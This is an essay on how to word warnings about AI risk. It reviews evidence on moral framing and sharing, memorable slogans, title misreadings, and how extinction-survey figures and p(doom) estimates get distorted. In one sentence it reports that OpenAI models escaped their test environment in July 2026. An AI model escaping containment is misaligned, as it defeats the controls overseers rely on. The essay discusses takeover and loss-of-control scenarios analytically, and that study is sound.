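The FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that tests wording for social campaigns, has tried moral frames in messages about AI. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) covers research with 8,255 people, 7,867 of whom took part in three survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants read one of 32 short messages, or no message, and answered questions about AI. Most of the messages were about bias, such as software that treats Black patients worse than white ones, and none was about extinction.

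The table shows some of the results, as changes in agreement compared with people who read no message.

| Message | Belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75% (not significant) |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −3.99% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57% (marginal) |

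Messages explaining that people choose the data, design the systems and interpret the results also reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans, by 4% to 6%.

These changes are small and were measured minutes after people read the messages. Adding power to the "echo" metaphor seems to help, perhaps because it identifies a wrongdoer, but FrameWorks doesn't report a test directly comparing the two versions. With 32 messages and several outcomes for each, some results would also have passed the usual 5% threshold by chance. FrameWorks recommends leading with the value of justice, and its guide for campaigners says that this value helped survey participants see how biased AI harms marginalised communities. It publishes no figures for that effect or for policy support, although the surveys asked about policy support. Because the published results concern people's beliefs about bias, a campaign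 can't infer from them that people will want new laws.

The evidence is also dated. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and it appears only in the last of the three experiments. FrameWorks interviewed 50 more people in August 2024, but the percentages were measured when most of the public had not used a chatbot.

This advice poses a more basic problem for a campaign about losing control of AI. FrameWorks recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and is not conscious. In its focus groups and interviews, this definition seemed to reassure people who had feared that AI would take over, and FrameWorks counts that as a success because it wants attention on present injustice. But the reassurance depends on the bad inference that AI can't take over if it isn't conscious. The OpenAI models that got out of their test environment in July 2026 did not need to be conscious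 to do it. Here the injustice frame does compete with concern about losing control, even though Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that extinction headlines distract from immediate harms.

One of the sample messages also appears to reverse the facts. It says that insurers' software labels patients with low past spending as high risk and therefore denies them care. In the best-known case of this kind, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented in 2019, the software treated low spending as a sign of low need, so it passed over Black patients who were as sick as the white patients it selected for extra help. A reader could understand the intended moral and still misunderstand how the injustice happens.

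### What moral language does to sharing

Campaigners often choose moral language because they expect it to spread. The main evidence is *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017), an analysis of 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. The researchers counted a word as moral-emotional if it was on both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words, as "hate" is. Each extra moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets on average, after they adjusted for factors such as the sender's number of followers. On gun control and climate change, the effect was stronger among people who shared the sender's politics.

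The claimed effect compounds, so three such words would multiply the expected number of retweets by 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.73. A post that would otherwise get 10 retweets would get about 17. An ordinary account whose posts average half a retweet would still average less than one.

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced the original results from the original data, then applied the method to six other sets of tweets. Before they adjusted for other factors, moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in only two of the six, and with less sharing in the set about #MeToo. They also counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. The letter count was associated with more sharing in four of the six sets, and predicted sharing better than moral-emotional words alone in five. Letters have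 no plausible effect on sharing, so this shows that a statistically significant correlation is easy to find in datasets this large and messy, and may mean very little. Burton and colleagues concluded that this kind of evidence can't establish an effect of moral language, but they did not rule one out.

The newest results support a real but smaller correlation. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, repeated the study on 849,266 messages, using an analysis plan registered in advance, and found 15% more sharing per word. They also pooled 27 studies from five laboratories and got 12%, with a confidence interval from 6% to 19%. (FORRT's entry on the 2017 study gives 13%, from the published abstract.) At 12%, three words would turn 10 retweets into about 14. Registering the plan makes it harder to choose an analysis for its result,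 but these findings still don't show that the words cause the extra sharing.

In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, a report on unfinished work, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) used a language model instead of word lists to detect moral content. They found a significant positive relationship in seven of nine datasets, usually much larger than before. Those larger figures don't show that the original 20% was too low, because for three of the topics the older figures they compare against are for purely moral words, which Brady, Wills and colleagues had found to have little or no effect. The language model also agreed with human judges only slightly more often than the word lists did, 72% of the time against 68% to 70%.

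Word lists are a poor measure of moral framing. Burton and colleagues give "kill" as an example of a moral-emotional word, so a word list would count "AI could kill everyone" as moral framing even though it blames nobody. Whom a message blames may also matter. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a 2025 study of Chinese social media, found that the effect depended on the topic and on whom posts blamed, and could reverse.

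Even if moral words do cause sharing, this doesn't show that they persuade anyone, because people may repost something they already agree with or want to mock. *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media* (Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2025) compared sharing petitions with signing them, using about 1.3 million posts that linked to 24,785 petitions. Petitions that people shared with more outrage got more likes and reposts but no more signatures. Language about taking action, language about helping others, and words such as "we" and "us" were associated with more signatures but had little association with reposts. These findings are also correlational, and outrage may have brought in some signatures indirectly by getting petitions seen. Still, a campaign that judges its wording by reposts could easily choose the wrong wording.

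Moral-emotional posts may also make later persuasion harder, which is a problem for a campaign that needs votes from both parties. In experiments reported in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025), participants saw people who shared such messages as more committed to their own party, but as less open-minded and less worth talking to for the other side.

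### The cost of moral conviction

A moral frame can persuade people and still make compromise harder to reach, because people tend to resist trading away something they regard as a matter of right and wrong. In experiments on crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms, moral arguments against the technology persuaded people but made them less willing to compromise. Practical arguments also persuaded people, and left them seeing the issue as less of a moral one.

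In 2016 Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin reported that 64% of the Americans they surveyed opposed genetically modified food, and that 71% of these opponents wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. A safety study can't change the mind of someone who holds that view. Some opposition to AI may be similar, but the questions Eom and colleagues asked about morality and boundaries don't show whether a person would drop the objection if AI proved safe. The difference matters to a campaign for a conditional ban, because supporters who would never accept the technology will feel betrayed when the condition is met.

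Moral appeals also sometimes backfire. *Forced to Face the Truth*, by Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, pooled over 400 studies of moral reminders, such as appeals to behave more generously or honestly. The average effect was positive but modest (0.24 standard deviations), and 12% of the studies found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

The best reply to these worries is that some choices about AI really are moral ones. *Moral Dimensions of Political Attitudes and Behavior*, a book chapter that treats moral conviction as a source of polarisation, also says that many political decisions can't be separated from hard moral questions. One such question is whether a company may expose people to a risk of death without their consent. A speaker who discusses only costs and benefits leaves out the main objection to doing so. Refusing to compromise isn't always a fault either, as the campaign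 against slavery showed.

This reply works less well where the disagreement is about facts. Hinton and LeCun agree that killing everyone would be wrong, but disagree about whether AI is likely to do it. Someone who builds AI because they sincerely think the danger is imaginary may be badly mistaken, or negligent in not checking, but they are not knowingly risking anyone's life. A campaign that accuses them of doing so still has to make the case that the danger is real.

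## Writing the short phrase

A warning on a placard, in a headline or on a book cover has to fit in a few words. People need to remember those words well enough to repeat them, and people who have read nothing else need to understand them roughly as the writer meant them. The qualities that make a phrase memorable often make it easier to misunderstand.

### What people remember

Some of the best evidence on memorable wording comes from films. *You had me at hello* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Cheng and colleagues, 2012) compared lines from the scripts of about 1,000 films. Each line that IMDb users had listed as memorable was paired with an unlisted line of the same length, spoken by the same character at nearly the same point in the film. In the roughly 2,200 pairs, the speaker and the scene could not easily explain why only one line was listed.

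The memorable lines tended to combine unusual words with ordinary grammar. In about 60% of pairs, the memorable line had the less common words, judged against newspaper text, but its mix of parts of speech was if anything more typical. Memorable lines were also more general, which makes them easier to use in new situations. Where the two lines differed, the memorable one had fewer third-person pronouns in 64% of pairs, fewer past-tense verbs in 58%, and more uses of "a" or "an" in 57%. In advertising slogans, only 15% of verbs were in the past tense, compared with 21% in memorable film lines and 27% in the other film lines.

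These are weak tendencies. A program that combined measures of distinctiveness, generality and similarity to slogans picked the memorable line 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. About 11,300 people tried an online version of the task and did better, averaging 72%. An IMDb listing shows only that somebody enjoyed a line enough to type it in, and doesn't test whether people remember it. Nobody tested whether rewriting a dull line would make it catch on.

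People may not remember a phrase they like. In *Intel Inside*, Hodges, Estes and Warren (2023) studied 820 brand slogans and also ran laboratory experiments and a field study. People preferred slogans that were short, abstract and made of common words, but were more likely to remember slogans that were longer, concrete and made of rarer words. Their explanation is that easy words feel pleasant and are processed quickly, while harder words demand attention. The finding contradicts the usual advice to make a slogan as short as possible. It may also help explain why "grey goo" and "stochastic parrots" have lasted, since both name a concrete thing that few people had thought about before.

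### Rhyme, rhythm and belief

Rhyme seems to make a saying sound truer. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, asked 60 American students to rate the accuracy of 30 unfamiliar sayings on a nine-point scale. Each student saw some in their original form, such as "Woes unite foes", and others with a synonym that removed the rhyme, such as "Woes unite enemies". The rhyming versions averaged 6.38 and the two sets of altered versions averaged 5.15 and 5.33, although students found all of them about equally easy to understand. When asked, none of the students thought rhyming sayings were more accurate in general. The same researchers reported in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000) that the advantage shrank when they cautioned people to separate a saying's poetry from its content.

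A replication in Croatia found a much smaller effect. Tonković and Marković (2025), in *Bez alata nema posla. Efekt rime u izrekama*, had 153 young adults rate Croatian sayings on a seven-point scale. Rhyming sayings averaged 5.28, which fell to 5.04 when a synonym broke the rhyme. Sayings that had never rhymed scored 4.96 with or without a similar edit, so the awkwardness of the synonyms probably doesn't explain the drop. They conclude that the effect persists when people are told to ignore style, because the instruction made no statistically significant difference. But the gap was only 0.09 points among people who got the instruction, compared with 0.24 among those who did not, so the study may have been too small to show whether the instruction helped.

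Other kinds of patterned language have similarly small effects. An antimetabole repeats words in reverse order, as in "Success is getting what you want. Happiness is wanting what you get." In a poster on four studies, Kara-Yakoubian, Walker and Sharpinskyi (2020) reported that people rated such sentences 0.04 to 0.20 points more accurate than plain paraphrases, and the smallest difference was not significant. Hansen and Wänke (2010) reported that concrete wording also makes statements seem truer, but two later replications, with 246 and 220 people, found effects too small to distinguish from zero. A concrete image may therefore help people remember a warning without making them believe it.

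All of these experiments used sayings or facts that people had little reason to dispute, so a rhyme will probably help much less with a claim that listeners already think is absurd. Memorable wording may have a larger effect indirectly, by getting a phrase repeated. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* describes a well-supported tendency to judge repeated statements as truer than new ones. Researchers have found it in people aged 5 to 80 and with material from trivia to news headlines. Repetition can also make false statements seem truer, including distorted versions of a warning.

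### Checking a phrase before using it

The features that make a phrase easy to reuse are partly the absence of details. A sentence that says who did what, when and under which conditions fits one situation. Without those details it fits many, including some that its writer never had in mind. A campaign can't avoid this trade-off, but it can find out beforehand what it is giving up:

1. Write the full claim in one or two sentences, as its author would defend it to a hostile expert.
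2. Mark the six parts: harm, cause, likelihood, date, condition and demand. Some may be missing even here.
3. Put the phrase beside the full claim and note which parts it keeps, changes or drops.
4. List the wrong readings that a stranger could give the phrase, including those of an opponent who wants to mock it and a supporter who takes it too far.

A colleague from another department would do the last step better than the author, because someone who knows what a phrase means finds it hard to see what else it could mean.

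*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a good phrase to try this on, because Yudkowsky and Soares mean the title literally and their book states the full claim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the same institute, quotes the key qualifications. The claim is about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and it applies if someone builds this with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI.

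| Part | Full claim | Title |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | every human being dies | kept |
| Cause | artificial superintelligence, whoever builds it | reduced to "it" |
| Likelihood | close to certain | kept, through the flat "dies" |
| Date | none | none |
| Condition | someone builds it with roughly today's methods and understanding | only "if anyone builds it" |
| Demand | a worldwide halt to its development | dropped |

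The title does well on harm and likelihood, the parts campaigners are most often tempted to soften. "Anyone" is also well chosen, because it rules out the idea that superintelligence would be safe if the right company or country built it. The two balanced halves are easy to say, and they recall "If you build it, he will come", from the 1989 film *Field of Dreams*.

A stranger could still go wrong in several ways:

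- "It" means AI in general. Since companies have already built AI and people are still alive, the authors must be wrong.
- Superintelligence can never be safe, whatever people learn about it.
- Someone will certainly build it, so everyone is doomed.
- "Everyone dies" is an exaggeration for effect.
- Anything that stops the builders is justified, a reading that matters because some people have blamed the book's message for violence.

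Most of the trouble comes from "it", a pronoun with nothing to refer to. Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post named after the book, in effect called the title "rather self-explanatory" but still added that "it" meant "sufficiently powerful AI". The subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, makes the meaning clear to anyone holding the book, but people tend to repeat a title without its subtitle. "If anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, everyone dies" would prevent the first two misreadings, but it is three words longer and loses most of the rhythm. It is unknown whether this version would spread as widely.

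### How readers took the title

Several published reactions contain errors from this list. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* conveys the harm correctly, quoting Yudkowsky and Soares's statement that they do not mean their book's title as hyperbole. But it then says they believe AI research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines. They do expect this if nobody intervenes, but their book argues for intervening, and the review itself describes it as a proposal to outlaw AI progress. Huntington's (2026) review in a family-medicine journal, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, correctly explains that the book isn't about current AI, but drops the "if" by saying "ASI is coming".

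Other critics understood the claim and rejected it. Lawfare considers it unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI with human values, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book contains less evidence than its title leads readers to expect. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have an interest in the answer. Their complaint is still fair to raise about any title this confident, because "everyone dies" requires stronger proof than "everyone might die."

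*If You Build It, Their Monopoly Dies* (Moonlight, 2026) offers a more hostile reading, reworking the original title to argue that the warning is a privileged group's attempt to protect its monopoly. This doesn't fit the demand for a halt, which would apply to the leading companies too. But the original title leaves out that demand, so a reader who knows only the title has to guess what the authors want.

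The book's supporters disagree about how likely extinction is, even in the endorsements Soares lists in its online supplement. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser, accepts that superhuman AI "would almost certainly lead to global human annihilation". Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommends the book as an account of risks that AI "could pose". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the US military's AI centre, doubts that the current path leads to extinction but wants precautions against the worst case. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes loss of control as the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI, which leaves more room for exceptions than the book's title does.

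Endorsements from people like Bernanke and Shanahan suggest that a blunt title need not drive away readers with milder views. But they are a poor sample, because publishers don't print the reactions of people who didn't read past the cover. In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Albergotti (2025) reports that Yudkowsky accepts some people may be turned off, but says someone "just has to say what's actually happening". This defends the title as honest, and would hold even if a softer title persuaded more people.

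### Four phrases that changed their meaning

The title is recent, and its meaning may still change. Four older phrases show how this can happen and how little the people who coined them could do about it. These phrases are well known partly because they went wrong, so the retelling experiments in a later section are better suited to estimating how often slogans go wrong.

The phrase "grey goo" comes from nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler warned that tiny machines able to copy themselves from natural materials might escape control, outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. He reported that specialists called this the "gray goo problem" and added that the machines didn't have to be grey or gooey. The computer scientist Bill Joy took up the scenario in *Wired* in 2000, and Michael Crichton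 published a thriller about swarming nanomachines in 2002. Grey goo then became shorthand for the danger of nanotechnology in general, even though the danger Drexler described came from self-copying and most nanotechnology consists of materials and coatings, which can't copy themselves. In a published exchange in 2003, the chemist Richard Smalley accused Drexler and his circle of having "scared our children".

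Drexler told *Nature* in 2004, "I wish I had never used the term 'grey goo'." In a paper that year, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular factories would not need self-copying machines, and that building a runaway replicator would take deliberate and difficult engineering. This was partly a change of emphasis for Drexler, who had worried about accidents in his book. Specialists could read the paper, but it had no phrase that could compete with "grey goo".

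"12 years" went wrong in a different way, because people kept a roughly correct number but changed what it referred to. *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in October 2018, estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. It also found that in scenarios which kept warming to about that level, carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. *The Guardian* ran the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". In January 2019, the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the world would end in 12 years "if we don't address climate change". She later said she had not meant this literally.

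In the IPCC's report, 2030 was a milestone for cutting emissions, but in the slogan it became the date of the harm. The slogan also left out the ranges around every figure and the fact that 1.5°C was a chosen limit. Myles Allen, one of the report's lead authors, tried to correct this in an April 2019 article addressed to protesters. "Please stop saying something globally bad is going to happen in 2030," he wrote, explaining that every half degree matters and that there is no cliff edge at 1.5°C. By then campaigners had built speeches around the deadline, and opponents were mocking it as a prophecy that would fail. People could make the same mistake with a warning about AI that names a year.

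People who agreed with the warning in the "paperclip maximizer" story still changed it. In the popular version, a factory owner tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the Earth into paperclips. The lesson seems to be that people should be careful what they ask for. In the version Yudkowsky says he meant, the designers want something else entirely, but their training methods fail to put any chosen goal into the machine. It ends up pursuing something worthless, such as tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips. The popular version changes the cause of the failure and so implies that better instructions would prevent it, but they would not help in Yudkowsky's version.

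The early record doesn't show who changed what. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system, which is compatible with both versions. His widely read *Superintelligence* (2014) is close to the popular story, with an AI that manages a factory and is given the goal of making paperclips. LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, has since renamed its entry on the idea "squiggle maximizer", because squiggles don't sound like something a factory owner would request. The new name is more accurate, but the old one remains far better known outside that community. Paperclips are everyday objects with an obvious use, which made the example easy to remember but also made it easy to supply a reason why someone would want them.

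"Stochastic parrots" began as a description of language models and became an insult. Bender, Gebru and two co-authors introduced it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which discussed the energy use of ever larger language models, their biased and poorly documented training data, and the danger that readers would find meaning in fluent text that had none. They wrote that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". The phrase spread partly because of a public dispute over the paper, in which Gebru left Google. She said the company had fired her, and Google said she had resigned.

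People now use "stochastic parrot" to mean that AI is only mimicry and can't do anything impressive, or to mock those who think so. Sam Altman posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" in December 2022, and the American Dialect Society made the phrase its AI-related word of the year for 2023. The popular meaning has some basis in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which did deny that language models understand anything, but it leaves out the harms the paper listed. A model's success in mathematics may rebut the insult, but it doesn't address concerns about energy use or biased data.

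Bender and her co-authors have publicly corrected some misuses of their paper. The first footnote of the 2023 pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" to support a claim about the risks of AI with "human-competitive intelligence". Bender replied that the harms the paper described had never been about AI that was too powerful. A correction like this can reach people who read an open letter closely, but not everyone who uses "stochastic parrot" as an insult, many of whom have probably never heard of the paper.

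### The extinction statement of May 2023

The Center for AI Safety kept its statement short to attract signatures more than to encourage repetition. At 22 words, it is too long for a slogan: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told *The New York Times* that a long menu of proposed measures would have diluted the message. The short statement allowed experts to sign even if they disagreed about the nature of the danger or what to do about it.

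This worked, and more than 350 people had signed by the time the statement came out. They included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (another pioneer of neural networks), and the company heads Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. None of those three had signed the pause letter two months earlier, which asked their laboratories to stop some of their work. Nor did they sign the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, although Scher and colleagues put its signatories in the tens of thousands. Leaving out a specific demand seems to have been necessary to get their signatures. With them, the statement made it much harder to dismiss extinction from AI as a worry that only outsiders held.

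The same omission let the companies carry on as before without contradicting anything they had signed. "A global priority" could mean a treaty, more money for research or a few more conferences. The statement also names no cause of extinction, so a signer might fear terrorists with AI-designed viruses and think it absurd that an AI would act on its own. Nor does it give a likelihood. Even a signer who puts the risk at 1% can consistently call it a priority, because most people would want governments to work hard to prevent a 1% chance of extinction. The 59% of the public who agreed with the statement in Rethink Priorities' survey may have differed just as widely on these points.

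People who cite the statement tend to fill these gaps. Schweitzer Online's page for Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the statement as a warning that AI "poses a serious risk of human extinction", which adds a rough likelihood. Scher and colleagues cite it, among other evidence, for a broad consensus that misaligned AI is a significant threat, which adds a cause as well. Many signers would accept both additions, but their signatures are not evidence for either one, so a journalist who wants to know what a particular signer believes has to ask.

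## Stating probabilities and dates

A slogan doesn't need numbers, but people who take a warning seriously soon ask how likely the harm is and when it might happen. An estimate is one person's or group's answer to a specific question about a specific period, and others who answered the same question usually disagreed. The figure is the easiest part to repeat, so people often quote it without this context.

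In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), included the probability but left out the decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but a few lines later gave the deadline as 2030, which shortens ten years to about four. The error may come from the phrase "by the end of the decade" in Jacob Coxon's resignation post, which Hubinger was supporting.

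### "Half of AI researchers"

One of the most repeated claims about AI risk is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction. Its source is the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 replied. To fit in more questions, it asked many of the questions to only a random subset of the sample.

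The famous figure comes from 162 people who estimated the probability that people would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause human extinction or an equally lasting and severe "disempowerment of the human species". Half of them (81) answered 10% or more, and the median (the middle answer) was 10%. Another 149 people answered a broader question about the same outcome from "future AI advances" of any kind, and their median was 5%. Neither question set a time limit.

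The claim lost parts as it spread. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023), in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, told *New York Times* readers that "over 700 top academics and researchers" had answered. They combined the wording of the broader question with the result of the narrower one, but kept "disempowerment" in brackets. A month later, Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, mentioned only extinction, though some respondents may have been thinking of a future in which people survive but no longer decide anything. BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* dropped the 10% from the headline. Without that figure, even someone who puts the risk at one in a million could agree with the claim.

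Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, wrongly gave the question a response rate of 4% by dividing its 162 answers by the 4,271 people invited to the survey. Most of the 738 people who took part were never shown the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that random assignment makes each smaller group an unbiased sample of everyone who took part. With 162 answers, the margin of error on a share of 50% is about 8 percentage points, which is tolerable. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* makes a stronger objection, that 81 people are not "half of all AI researchers". It is stronger because 83% of those invited did not reply and most of the field was never invited.

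### What the larger survey found

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues. About 15% of those invited took part, or 2,778 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results.

| Outcome in the 2023 question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
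| The same, from failure to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The first row supports three different headlines: the median answer was 5%, the mean was 16%, and nearly half of the researchers said at least 10%. The mean is high because some people gave very high figures. The median can be 5% even though 47% said 10% or more because people like round numbers, and at most about 3% can have given an answer in between. "Researchers see a 10% chance" matches neither the median nor the mean in that row, and it wrongly suggests that they agreed. Semafor made a similar mistake when it reported that a majority saw "a 5% chance", since those people had said 5% or more.

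The second row is a reason for caution about small differences. Extinction from failing to control AI cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet its median was higher in both years. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this could be noise, or that a more specific story feels more probable. The larger survey later gave the same result, which makes noise a less convincing explanation.

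An accurate version of the claim fits in one sentence:

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median estimate was 5%, and 47% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more.

A speaker with less room should drop the 47% before dropping "disempowerment", because losing that word changes the harm.

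Even when stated accurately, the survey result is a summary of guesses. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association for AI research, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part because many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that he doubted most respondents were analysing the risk carefully. To check whether worried researchers had inflated the result, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and found that their median was also 5%. That is good evidence against inflation, but it also means that many of the estimates came from people who had barely considered the subject.

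The figure also depends on who answers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study, led by Ezra Karger, that asked about extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Many researchers are both hopeful and worried. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one.

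Anyone who uses the 5% should say that it dates from 2023, because there is no newer figure from the same series. The AI Impacts FAQ describes the results of a 2024 round as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the question instead of people, and still uses the 1,321 answers from 2023 as its human comparison. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, but that is a view about policy and can't update the 5%.

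### p(doom)

"p(doom)" is a person's stated probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* traced the term to LessWrong, where the programmer Tim Tyler used it in 2009 without specifying a time span or what counted as doom. It became a common topic among AI researchers in 2023. It reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

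Published lists make these estimates look like answers to the same question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts LeCun below 0.01%, Hinton at 10–20%, Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, at 46%, and Yudkowsky above 95%. Christiano's 46%, one of several probabilities he published in 2023, was for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave 20% for most humans dying in that period, so someone compiling a list could honestly use either number.

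Other lists and summaries have the same problem:

- Amodei's 25%, as Axios reports it, is the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.
- *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) credits the philosopher Toby Ord with a one-in-six chance of human extinction by 2100. Ord's estimate was for existential catastrophe, which includes permanent collapses that people survive.
- The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. "Catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion.

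Time spans and conditions vary just as much. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites an estimate by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that the risk of extinction is about 50%, with no stated period. Klainerman also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If Williams expects regulation, his overall estimate could be much lower than 70%.

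Some disagreement would remain even if everyone answered the same question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many knew little about basic ideas in AI safety. This lack of knowledge may explain some of the low estimates, though it does not show that those estimates are wrong.

The argument for publishing a p(doom) is that it is harder to be vague with a number than with an adjective. Hendrycks's estimate, which appears on If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, rose from about 20% to above 80% in two years, and calling him "very worried" throughout would have hidden that change. AI Impacts also argues that governments already rely on guesses about the future when they decide whether to regulate, so it is better to state those guesses publicly.

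One objection to stating a probability is that it looks like a measurement. Shendruk objects that Hubinger's 10% "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and events will rarely show whether an estimate was right, because a forecaster who said 10% would also have expected survival. But none of this makes the risk small, and someone who rejects every estimate for lack of data is no more justified in assuming 0% than 10%.

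Audiences also interpret these numbers differently from the people who state them. Axios suggests that inside an AI laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as a safety warning, since nobody would board a plane with those odds. Harari and colleagues had already compared AI to a plane that half its engineers gave a one-in-ten chance of crashing. Sundin replied that no such plane exists, and that asking for these estimates is like asking the Wright brothers how safe a jumbo jet would be. He is right that an aircraft engineer's 10% would rest on far better evidence. The comparison is more useful as a question about consent, because passengers would also refuse to board a plane whose engineers had no idea how safe it was.

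### Words or numbers

A campaign that distrusts p(doom) can use words instead. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". One reader could take "meaningful" as 2% and another as 40%. The same problem arose in 1951, when an intelligence report described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what they meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

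Defining probability terms does not reliably stop readers from misinterpreting them. The IPCC uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, "likely" for those above 66%, "unlikely" for those below 33% and "very unlikely" for those below 10%. In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked people to read sentences from IPCC reports and estimate the intended probabilities. Readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the definitions were. Many took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, even with the definitions available.

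In 2014 Budescu and colleagues reported the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages. Printing the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought readers' estimates closer to the intended values and helped them tell the terms apart, although many still gave figures outside the range.

People also read the same probability word as a higher probability when the outcome is worse, as Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011. If both effects apply to AI, readers of "extinction is very unlikely" will tend to infer a higher probability than the writer meant, because they pull the term towards 50% and because extinction is so bad.

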